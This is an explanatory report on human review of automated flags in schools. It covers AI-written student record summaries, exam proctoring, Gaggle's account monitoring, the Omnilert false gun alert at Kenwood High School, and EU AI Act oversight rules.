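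A teacher could correctly approve every plan she sees while the tool still treats the two groups differently. This makes some of the advice that schools receive less useful. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* tells teachers to avoid using AI for IEPs, behaviour plans and progress reports, because these require information from many sources over a long time, and to apply extra scrutiny if they use it anyway. That scrutiny might show that a plan ignores a student's disability, but it can't show that the tool would have written a kinder plan if the student's name were different.

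Leaving out the student's name, as MagicSchool advises, is an easy precaution. It removes the cue the test varied, but a long record may still suggest the student's background through languages spoken at home, previous schools or a relative's name.

### Links to the record

The simplest aid for a reviewer is a link from each claim to the entry that supports it. If the summary lists four detentions for Daniel but the record has only three, the teacher can find the error by opening the linked entries. Kahl and colleagues likewise say that physicians may need access to the source notes to verify a summary.

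Software can do much of this checking too. *One note in three* (2026) cites a test in which the best AI checker, with access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93% of the statements in hospital summaries.

But links only help a reviewer check what the summary includes. Every sentence about Daniel's attendance and detentions would have a working link, and the links might make the summary look more thorough than it is.

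A second AI that reads both the record and the summary doesn't reliably solve this problem. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made flawed copies of accurate medical notes, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. AI judges then assessed the notes against transcripts of the consultations. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing a fact, where chance would give 50%.

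The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Two methods worked this way, but the more sensitive one caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes.

A school could give every summary the same headings, including one for recent changes at home, and require the software to fill in each one or state that it found nothing. A reviewer can question "nothing found" under "changes at home" more easily than a missing sentence. This works better for bereavements than for circumstances nobody anticipated, because the school has to choose the headings in advance.

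### Lists of what the summary didn't use

If the software links a summary to the entries that support it, it can also list the entries that have no link. For Daniel, this list would contain only the counsellor's note, and a teacher would see it immediately.

To protect Daniel's privacy, the list could show only the note's date and type, while still letting a person with permission open the note. The list should also name any records the software couldn't access. Otherwise, a teacher might assume the software had searched the counsellor's files when it hadn't.

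For long records, the list needs some way to separate important omissions from trivial ones. Bedi and colleagues' system scores each sentence in the source on how important it is and how likely the summary is to have missed it. It shows the reviewer sentences that score high on both. The researchers set the cut-offs so that, on average, no more than 15% of the important omissions would go unflagged. This required reviewers to read a large part of the longer documents:

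| Source | Average length in sentences | Share flagged for review |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 26% |
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 52 | 29% |
| Hospital records | 115 | 62% |
| Notes used for discharge summaries | 359 | 66% |

Part of the difficulty is the definition of an omission. In the longest medical records, the labels used to set the cut-offs marked 61% of all sentences as important and missing from the summary. A summary a tenth as long as its source could hardly avoid many such omissions. A school that wants a short list has to either accept more missed omissions or define importance more narrowly.

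In the preliminary study, the flags helped clinicians identify more omissions without making reviews longer. The share that clinicians identified themselves rose only from 50% to 60%. The clinicians and the flags together covered 79%, so some clinicians presumably passed over flagged sentences that mattered.

Lin and colleagues use a shorter list. Their software learned from 5,000 hospital stays which sentences clinicians usually include in their own summaries, and it looks for similar sentences that the AI left out. Clinicians confirmed more than half of the ten candidates it suggested for each summary, and the check took less than 20 seconds. A school district could train such a system on old meeting summaries if it had enough of them. But if staff had rarely mentioned family circumstances in those summaries, the software would learn not to flag their omission.

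### Audits of many outputs

An audit can find patterns that neither links nor lists reveal. A district or supplier could write 100 fictional student records, run each several times under different names, and compare the recommendations. Using fictional records would protect real students' privacy. The auditors would need several names for each racial group, because a single name may also suggest social class or age. They would also need to repeat the audit when the supplier changed the model.

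The auditors could use the same records to test for omissions. If every record included one fact that should change the plan, such as a bereavement or a new diagnosis, they could count how many summaries mentioned it. They could also give the summaries to teachers and measure how many omissions the teachers caught, which would supply the missing evidence about reviewers in schools.

An audit can lead a supplier to change or withdraw a feature for every user, as Google did with its shortcut, whereas a teacher's edit changes only one plan. But the people at Daniel's meeting can't learn from an audit that his mother has died, so they still need the list of unused entries or somebody who knows him.

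Teachers' edits would be more useful if the school kept them alongside the original summaries. If teachers repeatedly add the same kind of fact, the supplier can change what the tool includes. But a small number of edits, like the low override rate on Studitory, doesn't show that the output was good. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that physicians changed an average of 31.5% of the text in AI-written hospital summaries and 44.8% in physician-written ones. The study interprets this as a sign that the AI's summaries were better. That may be right, but unnoticed omissions would also keep the figure low.

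## Flags from exam proctoring and account monitoring

When software flags more than staff have time to check, staff never review many of the flags. In 2021 an exam-proctoring company reported that schools and testing bodies had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its software flagged. Gaggle, which scans students' school accounts for signs of danger, has its own reviewers discard most flags before a school sees them. This saves schools a lot of work, but former reviewers say they had only seconds for each item, and they didn't know the students.

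### Exam recordings that nobody checked

Proctoring software monitors students who take exams at home. It often has access to the computer's camera, microphone and browser, according to Higher Ed Dive. It flags moments that look suspicious, such as a student repeatedly looking away from the screen. In the most automated version, no person watches the exam. The instructor receives the recording with the flags and decides whether the student cheated.

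The instructor can see what set off each flag, which a Wisconsin counsellor looking at a dropout score could not. But ProctorU (2021), a proctoring company, estimated that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours. That is less than four minutes per student, so even in nine hours the instructor would skip most of each recording. Much of the time would be spent on harmless events, since the software could flag a student if they rubbed their eyes or a dog barked.

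The 11% figure comes from the same press release, in which ProctorU announced that it would stop selling AI-only proctoring. ProctorU also cited a University of Iowa audit, which found that instructors had reviewed 14% of flagged sessions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives similar percentages but describes them as shares of instructors, not of sessions. If every instructor checked the most suspicious tenth of the flags, that might be a sensible use of limited time, but if nine in ten instructors never opened a recording, most students had no reviewer.

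Neither figure shows what happened to students whose flags nobody reviewed. EFF concluded that instructors were punishing students without watching the video, "perhaps the majority of the time". That may have happened, but instructors who never watch the recordings may also never act on the flags. ProctorU called this practice "record-and-ignore". Students would much rather have their flags ignored than be falsely accused, but the university would then have filmed them at home for no purpose.

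ProctorU put its own staff between the software and the instructor. A trained proctor would watch the exam live or review the recording afterwards. The proctor and one other person had to confirm suspicious behaviour before the company sent a report to the instructor, who still made the final decision. ProctorU's founder, Jarrod Morgan, told Higher Ed Dive that a person can tell whether a student has turned round to ask for an answer or to talk to a four-year-old who wants a drink.

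ProctorU sells human proctoring, so it had a commercial reason to publish figures that made AI-only proctoring look bad. But it was criticising a product it had sold itself, and the Iowa audit concerned software from Proctorio, a competitor. A more serious weakness is that ProctorU's announcement gave no figures on its proctors' performance, such as how many flags they dismissed or how often they were wrong. EFF asked proctoring companies to publish how many flags reviewers dismiss at each stage.

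These figures are five years old and describe a service that ProctorU has withdrawn, so they can't show how often instructors check flags today.

### The California bar exam

Company reviewers can also leave most of the checking to the institution. ExamSoft, another proctoring company, handled an online sitting of the California bar exam, the state's licensing exam for lawyers. According to EFF, it flagged more than 3,000 test takers, over a third of the total. After further review, the State Bar cleared 98% of them and implicated 47.

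ExamSoft had told US senators that trained proctors review its recordings and that a second person checks discrepancies. If that happened here, the reviewers still sent the State Bar more than 60 people for every one it eventually implicated. EFF sees this as evidence that human review by a company doesn't prevent false accusations. That is plausible, though some of the people cleared may have cheated without leaving enough evidence. A proctor who only decides whether someone else should look at a flag also has little reason to dismiss a doubtful one.

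The State Bar's review therefore mattered most. If it had checked a random 11% of the flagged people, it would have found about five of the 47 and left some 2,700 others under suspicion. It had a stronger reason to be thorough than an instructor giving a weekly quiz, because a finding of misconduct could keep someone out of the profession.

EFF warns that adding company reviewers could make instructors check flags less, because they would trust that the company had already checked them. It also reports that exam-takers with diabetes, who may need food or insulin during the test, were more or less told they would be flagged. An instructor who knows about the diabetes can clear such a flag in seconds, but a company proctor may see only a student reaching for something off camera.

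### From Gaggle's software to the school

About 1,500 American school districts use Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, The Seattle Times and the Associated Press). The software uses keywords and machine learning to scan emails, documents, chats and images in students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence.

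Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes how the company handles flags. A reviewer on its "Safety Team" reads the flagged item and the surrounding text, and discards the item if it looks harmless. Otherwise, a second reviewer decides how serious and urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school's chosen contacts about items that are worrying but not urgent, and calls them if someone seems to be in immediate danger. If nobody responds after three attempts and a child's life appears to be at risk, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

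The company's reviewers discard nearly everything. In Hetherington (2022), in *The Gaggle Safety Team*, the company says that more than 41 million items needed human review in the 2020–21 school year. Elsewhere it says that it analysed about 10 billion items in a year and that 0.0036% became incidents that an adult needed to know about. If both figures refer to 2020–21, there were about 360,000 incidents, so the reviewers discarded roughly 99% of what the software flagged. (Gaggle's wording is vague, but 0.0036% can't be a share of the flagged items. That would mean about 1,500 incidents nationwide, hardly more than one Kansas district later received in ten months.)

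Conor Scott, a former reviewer, gave the same figure from experience, telling Keierleber (2022) that "99% of the time" the software had flagged ordinary material, such as pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. Keierleber interviewed eight former Gaggle reviewers for the article, *Meet the gatekeepers of students’ private lives*, published by the education news site The 74. They said the software often flagged papers on *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

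Most of the first reviewers were contractors paid $10 an hour, and none of those interviewed had previously worked in school safety or mental health. They described their training as a slideshow and an online quiz. Gaggle pressured them to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. One contractor, Megan Waskiewicz, sometimes worked from the top of the bleachers at her child's basketball games. Another was glad to see harmless chatter because he could dismiss it quickly and spend longer on the conversations that worried him.

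Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, rejected the complaint that reviewers had too little time, saying that some people don't make decisions fast enough for the job. The company's spokeswoman called the contractors "the very, very first pass" and said they forwarded anything doubtful. This reduces the risk of missing a real threat, but the reviewer still has to notice that an item is doubtful, which is easy with a suicide note but harder with a long conversation in which the worrying sentence makes sense only after reading the previous thirty.

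Patterson also said that contractors kept the service affordable for schools. By a rough calculation, reviewing 41 million items at 300 an hour takes about 137,000 hours and costs about $1.4 million at $10 an hour. Spending a full minute on each item would take about 680,000 hours and cost about $6.8 million.

These accounts date from 2022 and come from a few people who had left Gaggle. The company still advertises that a human team based in the United States reviews every alert.

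### More than 1,200 alerts in Lawrence

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, started using Gaggle in November 2023. In roughly the first month, Gaggle recorded 408 detections and sent 188 alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Gaggle classed only nine of the alerts as urgent. Many others reached principals and mental health staff at night or at weekends, and some recipients had never heard of Gaggle because the district had left them out of the training. The superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologised to staff.

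Even so, the district considered this an improvement. Over the same period, its old keyword filter had produced 546,572 detections, far too many for anyone to read.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of the district's records over a longer period. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

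Reviewers may lack the context to tell that a flagged text is homework. Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Safety Management System*, a page for families, says that troubling words in a story or research project need no further action. The English teacher who set the story would recognise it, but a reviewer at Gaggle has no list of that week's assignments. The company says its staff have "no context or background on students" when they identify a possible problem. This anonymity protects students' privacy and may reduce bias, but it also prevents the first two people who read a story from asking whether it was homework.

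The Lawrence figures are hard to reconcile with Gaggle's advertising. On its current sales page, *K-12 Online Safety Management Software*, Gaggle promises "less than 1% false positives" but doesn't define the term. If a false positive is an alert that the school considers groundless, the rate in Lawrence was more than 60 times as high. If the 1% refers to everything Gaggle scans, the promise means very little, because Gaggle would keep it even if every alert were false. Less than 1% of the scanned content results in any alert.

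### Photographs the school couldn't see

Soon after the launch, administrators called in several students from a photography class because Gaggle had flagged their work for nudity. Security guards took one of them out of class for questioning, according to her account in the AI Incident Database. She later worked out that the flagged image was a portrait of two girls in tank tops. The students said none of the photographs showed nudity.

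The administrators couldn't check the alert because Gaggle had already removed the photographs from the students' accounts and the school had no way to view them, according to the Student Press Law Center's *SPLC Letter to LHS Budget* (2024). One student told The Budget, the high school's newspaper, that she "had to explain in detail every single photo". Some students had copies on their own devices, which showed that the alert was false. They got their work back only after months of complaints, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024). The district later adjusted the software's settings.

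When Gaggle believes an image is a sexual picture of a child, it reports the image to a national clearing house, as federal law requires, and tells the school that the image exists without sending it. There is good reason to keep real images of this kind from circulating among school staff, but withholding them means the school can question a student without having any evidence on which to overrule the flag. By Gaggle's account, two of its reviewers should have looked at each photograph first. If they did, they passed on a portrait of two clothed girls as possible nudity.

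The software can also act on text before the school has reviewed it. Suzana Kennedy, a student journalist, asked the district for records about Gaggle in 2024 and waited weeks for an answer. Kautsch's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* recounts from Kennedy's lawsuit that Gaggle was blocking the district's emails to her because of the words in the records she had requested. The district didn't know about the block, so it couldn't override it.

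### The students' lawsuit

Kennedy is one of nine current and former students who sued the district in August 2025. They allege that scanning every student's files without suspicion violates the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, the district argues that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school accounts and that the monitoring was lawful and kept students safe.

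The district let its Gaggle contract end in summer 2025 and switched to ManagedMethods, a cheaper product that also scans students' accounts. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reported that a district team managed the alerts during the first months. These reviewers are closer to the schools than Gaggle's contractors were, but reviewing the alerts adds to the district's workload.

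In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil dismissed the claims of students who had already graduated and the claims against the school board and two administrators. She allowed the constitutional claims against the district to continue and ruled that changing suppliers didn't end the case (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). She later ordered the district to pay the students more than $113,000 in legal fees because it had delayed releasing public records. At the end of September, Schneider (2026) reported in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a jury trial was due in January 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful.

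### Who looks first

The table compares the original proctoring arrangement, ProctorU's redesign and Gaggle.

| | AI-only proctoring (to 2021) | ProctorU's 2021 redesign | Gaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | The instructor | A company proctor | A company reviewer |
| What the first reviewer knows | The course, and often the student | What the recording shows | The flagged item and the text around it |
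| Time for each review | Under 4 minutes per student, by ProctorU's estimate | ProctorU gave no figure | About 12 seconds, by former reviewers' accounts |
| After the first reviewer dismisses a flag | The recording stays on file | The instructor gets no report | Gaggle deletes the item after 30 days |

Speed is the best argument for having company staff review flags first. If a student writes a suicide note at two in the morning, the counsellor who knows him is asleep. Gaggle has reviewers working at all hours and said in 2022 that it responded to the most serious incidents in about 15 minutes. Flags for suspected cheating are less urgent and can wait a week until the instructor has time to watch the recording.

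This argument covers only urgent alerts. About 95% of the first alerts in Lawrence were non-urgent, so someone at the school could have read them the next morning with a list of current assignments. Gaggle's reviewers would still have had to remove most of the software's flags first, because no school has the staff to read them all.

The 30-day deletion rule protects students whose harmless messages were flagged, but it also destroys the evidence needed to measure how often reviewers discard a real threat. Gaggle could have a second person re-read a random sample before deletion. Sampling one in every thousand of the 41 million items would mean re-reading 41,000 a year, which would take about 680 hours at a minute each.

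If Gaggle sends the school an alert, the company keeps the record much longer, until the student leaves the district, the contract ends or the district asks for a full purge. A school's decision that the alert was a nonissue is not one of those conditions, so a short story that worried a reviewer in ninth grade could stay on file until graduation. Lawrence also collected data on minor detections, such as swearing, that never triggered an alert.

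### Why the nonissue rate can't settle the matter

Two thirds may be quite a low share of false alarms for a rare danger. About 70% of Wisconsin's red labels were also wrong, and those predicted something much more common than a suicide attempt. In Lawrence, the remaining third amounts to some 400 alerts. If each of the 800 nonissues took a staff member 20 minutes, the total would be about 270 hours, which most people would think worthwhile to save even one student's life.

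District officials say the software has saved lives. Lewis said so within weeks of the launch, and officials have credited it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In July 2024, the school board voted six to one to renew the contract. At a meeting that month, board member Anne Costello said, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." A former Gaggle employee recalled finding a student's suicide note and said schools had told her of alerts about students they would never have expected to be suffering.

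An alert like that is very valuable because the school would otherwise have known nothing. Other correct alerts add much less. In Minneapolis, Gaggle flagged a class assignment in which 14-year-old Teeth Logsdon-Wallace described an earlier suicide attempt and how music had helped him since. He had written about suicide, so the alert was accurate in that sense, but he had written it for a teacher to read and considered the alert a violation of his privacy. A school could count the alert as an issue or a nonissue, and neither label would show whether the alert helped him.

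Claims about lives saved have the same problem. Gaggle said its alerts saved 1,408 students in 2020–21 who were attempting or planning suicide, which assumes that all of them would otherwise have died. When the Lawrence district asked for evidence in 2024, Gaggle cited a survey in which users thought their monitoring software had prevented a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. At that rate, Gaggle would have prevented about 27,500 suicides over two years among its 5.5 million students at the time, roughly ten times what its own annual figure implies.

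Even a correct alert can lead to harm, depending on how adults respond. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of these may have prevented a death, but a lawyer who spoke to Lurye said many children remember such examinations as traumatic. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican wrote a joke about killing "all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which left principals little discretion even if they thought a threat was a joke. Patterson said the school should have treated it as a "teachable moment".

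The nonissue rate also doesn't count the students the software missed. A supplier could lower the rate by sending only the most obvious cases, but more students in danger would then go unnoticed. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that students find ways round the software once they know it is flagging them. Monitoring also harms some students who never triggered an alert. A girl in Oklahoma said she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

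But some staff think false alarms have benefits. Chele Pierce, another Vancouver counsellor, said an alert gives her a chance to meet a student she might not otherwise have met. Her view is reasonable when the alert leads to a friendly chat in her office, but less so when it leads to a visit from security guards.

To judge whether monitoring is worthwhile, a district would have to compare what happens to students with and without it. Bryan and Lurye reported in 2025 that no independent research had shown that monitoring software measurably reduces suicide or violence. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor, so the comparison should include what that counsellor could have done. Without a proper trial, staff could still record for each alert whether they already knew about the problem and whether they were able to help. Lawrence apparently kept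 no such evaluation. In *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, Budington asked the district in 2024 for any evidence that the software worked or was biased. The district had no audits, only a summary of alert counts by category.

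## The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, school safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, took about two minutes to decide that a gun alert from Kenwood High School was a false alarm, and they cancelled it. The principal, who had received the same alert, missed the cancellation and reported the alert to a police officer. Police arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation, drew their guns and handcuffed a student who had been holding a bag of chips. Gaggle's reviewers often lack the context to judge a flag, but the county's staff could see enough to judge this alert correctly.

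### From the camera to the police

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches the video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County introduced it in 2023 and had it running in all its schools by the following spring. Taki Allen, who was 16, was waiting outside Kenwood with friends after football practice when the software picked out something in his hand. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives the times:

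| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (the police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Allen told reporters that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. He and three friends later sued, alleging that police had handcuffed and searched all four of them.

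Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, rather than simply mistaking a chip bag for a gun. If so, training the software to recognise chip bags might not prevent another false alarm.

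Omnilert's monitoring staff had looked at the image before the district did. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the inspector general found that these staff filter out 96% of the software's flags, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would produce 400 alerts to the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police. Because nearly every alert ends without a police response, how the district tells people to stand down matters as much as how it warns them.

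In their lawsuit, the students fault Omnilert's staff for forwarding the image. Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and passing it on for human review. Forwarding doubtful images is sensible if the next reviewer can resolve the doubt before anybody acts, but at Kenwood the alert also went to people who weren't supposed to review it.

### Who could decide and who was only informed

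Under the district's procedure, trained staff in its Department of School Safety either validate an alert or cancel it. If they validate it, the department notifies the county police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Other administrators receive both the alerts and the cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. If the three people who cancelled it were among them, the other twelve received an image of a possible gun but had no decision to make about it.

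The district alerted many people at once so that they could respond quickly. When the system launched in 2023, April Lewis, who ran the school safety office, said that alerts would go to administrators, school resource officers and the county police because "seconds matter" (WYPR, *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week*). If the gun is real, a principal who knows about it immediately can keep people indoors.

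A principal can hardly ignore a picture of an apparent gunman at her school, because students may die if the gun is real and she does nothing. The procedure gave Kenwood's principal no authority to validate the alert, but she could still contact a police officer. An informal report brought armed officers to the school, just as a validated alert would have.

The police department's own representative had already helped cancel the alert, and ten of the department's staff were on the distribution list. But because the alert came after school hours, the school resource officer called the local precinct. The officers who responded were answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", though the software had flagged only an object and three people had ruled it out. The inspector general found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, WMAR reported.

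### What the principal saw

The principal received the alert as a text message, tapped the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

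A careful reviewer would enlarge the image, but on this display, doing so made it easier to miss that somebody had already judged it.

The students' complaint alleges that the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). If that is right, the cancellation was probably already on her phone, as a separate message, when she opened the video. Her ability to open a cancelled alert and mistake it for a live one would then have been a bigger problem than the picture.

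The alert may also have looked more certain than it was. According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Since fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required a call to the police, a 90% score could be accurate only if the software rarely gave scores that high. Not all the other alerts were plain mistakes, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But as with Wisconsin's dropout scores, staff would have needed to know how often similar scores had been right to judge this one.

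It isn't clear whether the principal tried to reach the safety staff before or after she contacted the school resource officer. If she tried before and nobody answered, the district needed more people to answer the phone or a rule for unanswered calls. If she tried only afterwards, she skipped the step that would have stopped the mistake. The lawsuit alleges that she sent the officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active.

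She may never have learned the procedure properly. The district told investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general couldn't verify this. The report also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and given no individual training.

### The finding of no bias

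Some complaints to the inspector general claimed that the software flagged disadvantaged students and students of color more often than others. Allen is Black. The report concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" in this case, because the software analyzes a moving object, not a person's race or gender.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees. He told WMAR that he thinks the system would raise a false alarm about a Black person walking a dog at the school but not about a white woman doing the same. He also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

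The inspector general's reasoning covers only part of this. Software that takes no account of race can still produce more false alarms about one group, for example if it identifies objects less accurately in darker hands or in the light at particular schools. To find out, investigators would have to compare how often it wrongly flags students of different races in similar situations. Neither The Baltimore Banner nor WMAR describes such a comparison, so the claim that the software is biased has been neither proved nor disproved. Examining the software could not answer Davis's question about the principal, because it concerns a human decision.

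### Which changes would have stopped the police

The inspector general's main recommendations were that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff view them in the Omnilert app instead of relying on text messages, and that executive staff and the police have biannual training. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It has since retrained all its administrators, and the police have reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

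A shorter list of recipients would have prevented this mistake if it had left out the principal, and it would make similar mistakes less likely. Suppose a district cancels 3,000 alerts, each sent to 12 people who have no decision to make. That creates 36,000 chances for somebody to miss a cancellation. Even if only one in 10,000 leads to a call to the police, three or four armed responses would follow. If each alert went to four such people instead, there would be about one.

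The district could wait to tell the principal about an alert until safety staff validate it. The drawback is that she may be the person best placed to protect students from a real gun. At Kenwood the delay would have been about two minutes, which seems reasonable when fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts requires the police. But if the reviewers didn't answer, nobody at the school would know about the alert, so the system would have to notify the principal automatically after, say, three minutes without a decision.

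Moving everyone to one app would help only if the app made the cancellation impossible to miss. The inspector general argued for the move because everyone would see the alert in the same format. But if users could still enlarge the picture until the cancellation was no longer visible, fifteen people could make the same mistake instead of one.

Training might have worked. The district now has a rule that administrators with concerns should speak directly to the head of school safety or the head of schools. A principal who had practised this might have called one of them first and learned within a minute that there was no gun. But she would have to remember the training while believing she was looking at an armed student, perhaps years after the last session, and it can't help if nobody answers the phone.

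*Omnilert*, a web page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system. It also recommends that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers and tell the officers when a call started with an AI alert.

A check by the dispatcher is probably the most reliable of these remedies, because it would work no matter why the caller had missed the cancellation. It need not delay help, since officers could set off while the dispatcher checked. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. The dispatcher would have to know that the report came from Omnilert. The complaint quotes an officer at the scene telling the students, "it's the Omnilert," so someone in the police response apparently did know.

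The group also proposes requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule alone would not have helped, because the principal didn't know the alert had been cancelled.

### Replacing the image after a cancellation

The district could also change what a cancelled alert looks like. Each text message would contain only a link to the alert's current status. Once staff cancelled an alert, a notice would replace the picture on every screen, even where it was already open: "Cancelled at 7:06 p.m. by School Safety. No gun seen. Do not call the police about this alert." A telephone number for anyone who disagreed would appear below the notice.

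This remedy is an inference from how the Kenwood alert failed, and no one is known to have tested it. But the principal watched the video through a link, so the system could have changed what the link displayed. If she opened it more than ten minutes after the cancellation, as the students allege, she would have seen the notice and had no picture to send.

It would not have helped if she had taken the screenshot at 7:05, because nobody can recall an image saved to a phone. If the picture were stamped "Not yet reviewed" with the time, the next person would at least know what to check. A phone with a poor connection might also keep showing the old picture, so the page should hide the image if it can't confirm the alert's status.

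The greater danger is that the reviewers might cancel an alert about a real gun. Removing the image from every screen could then stop the one person who recognises the student from correcting them. The system should therefore let recipients reopen the image after reading the notice, with the word "cancelled" fixed across it at any magnification. A principal who still saw a gun could then call the number, or 911, knowing that three people had seen the same image and disagreed with her.

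### Since the incident

Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner in November 2025 that Allen had gone into therapy and was avoiding the benches where police had detained him. The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using this or any comparable system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

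In their complaint, the students accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). That goes too far, since the district had a protocol under which three people caught the error in two minutes. The evidence better supports the inspector general's criticism that weaknesses in the procedures allowed people to pass cancelled alerts to the police as if they were active. No court has yet ruled on the students' claims.

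The district is standing by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), and the complaint says the system is still running at Kenwood. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reports that the school board approved the $2.66 million contract in August 2023 and that it lasts until May 2027. The district has announced two changes, retraining and reminders. It hasn't said publicly whether it has shortened the list of recipients or moved everyone to the app.

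Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms but could also cause it to miss guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its software was running at the school but failed to identify the gunman's pistol before he fired.

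## What laws require of a human reviewer

The students who sued over the gun alert at Kenwood want a court to order proper procedures for checking such alerts. The European Union already has similar requirements in its AI Act. Suppliers of some educational software will have to design it so that a person can understand and override it, and schools will have to assign somebody competent to oversee it. These requirements were to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027.

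European data protection law and new rules in California give students extra rights when no person was really involved in a decision, so someone has to define what counts as real involvement.

### Educational uses that count as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight rules cover systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems for deciding who gets into a school, university or course, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education a student should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads this list. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table uses examples from a matching web page, the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*:

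| Use of AI | Classification |
|---|---|
| Evaluating applications for admission | High-risk |
| Proposing marks for tests that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Recommending a placement for a student with special educational needs | High-risk |
| Watching for cheating during an exam | High-risk |
| Averaging a student's marks | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Confirming a human proctor's suspicion of cheating | Exempt, as a check on work a person has already done |
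| Checking homework for plagiarism | Not on the list |
| Monitoring behaviour in corridors and cafeterias | Not on the list |
| Giving students feedback on pronunciation that teachers don't use for grades | Not on the list |

The list leaves out some of the flags that can hurt students most. A student accused of copying homework may face the same penalty as one accused of cheating in an exam, but only the software that looks for cheating in exams is high-risk. Gaggle's scans of student accounts and Omnilert's gun alerts would probably fall outside the educational list because they don't look for cheating in tests, though cameras that identify people by their faces can be high-risk under another part of the Act. The examples don't mention dropout predictions. A dropout score would probably be on the list if it steered students into an easier programme, but probably not if it only prompted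 a conversation.

A supplier can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A supplier can claim an exemption if the software only does a minor or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics or behaviour.

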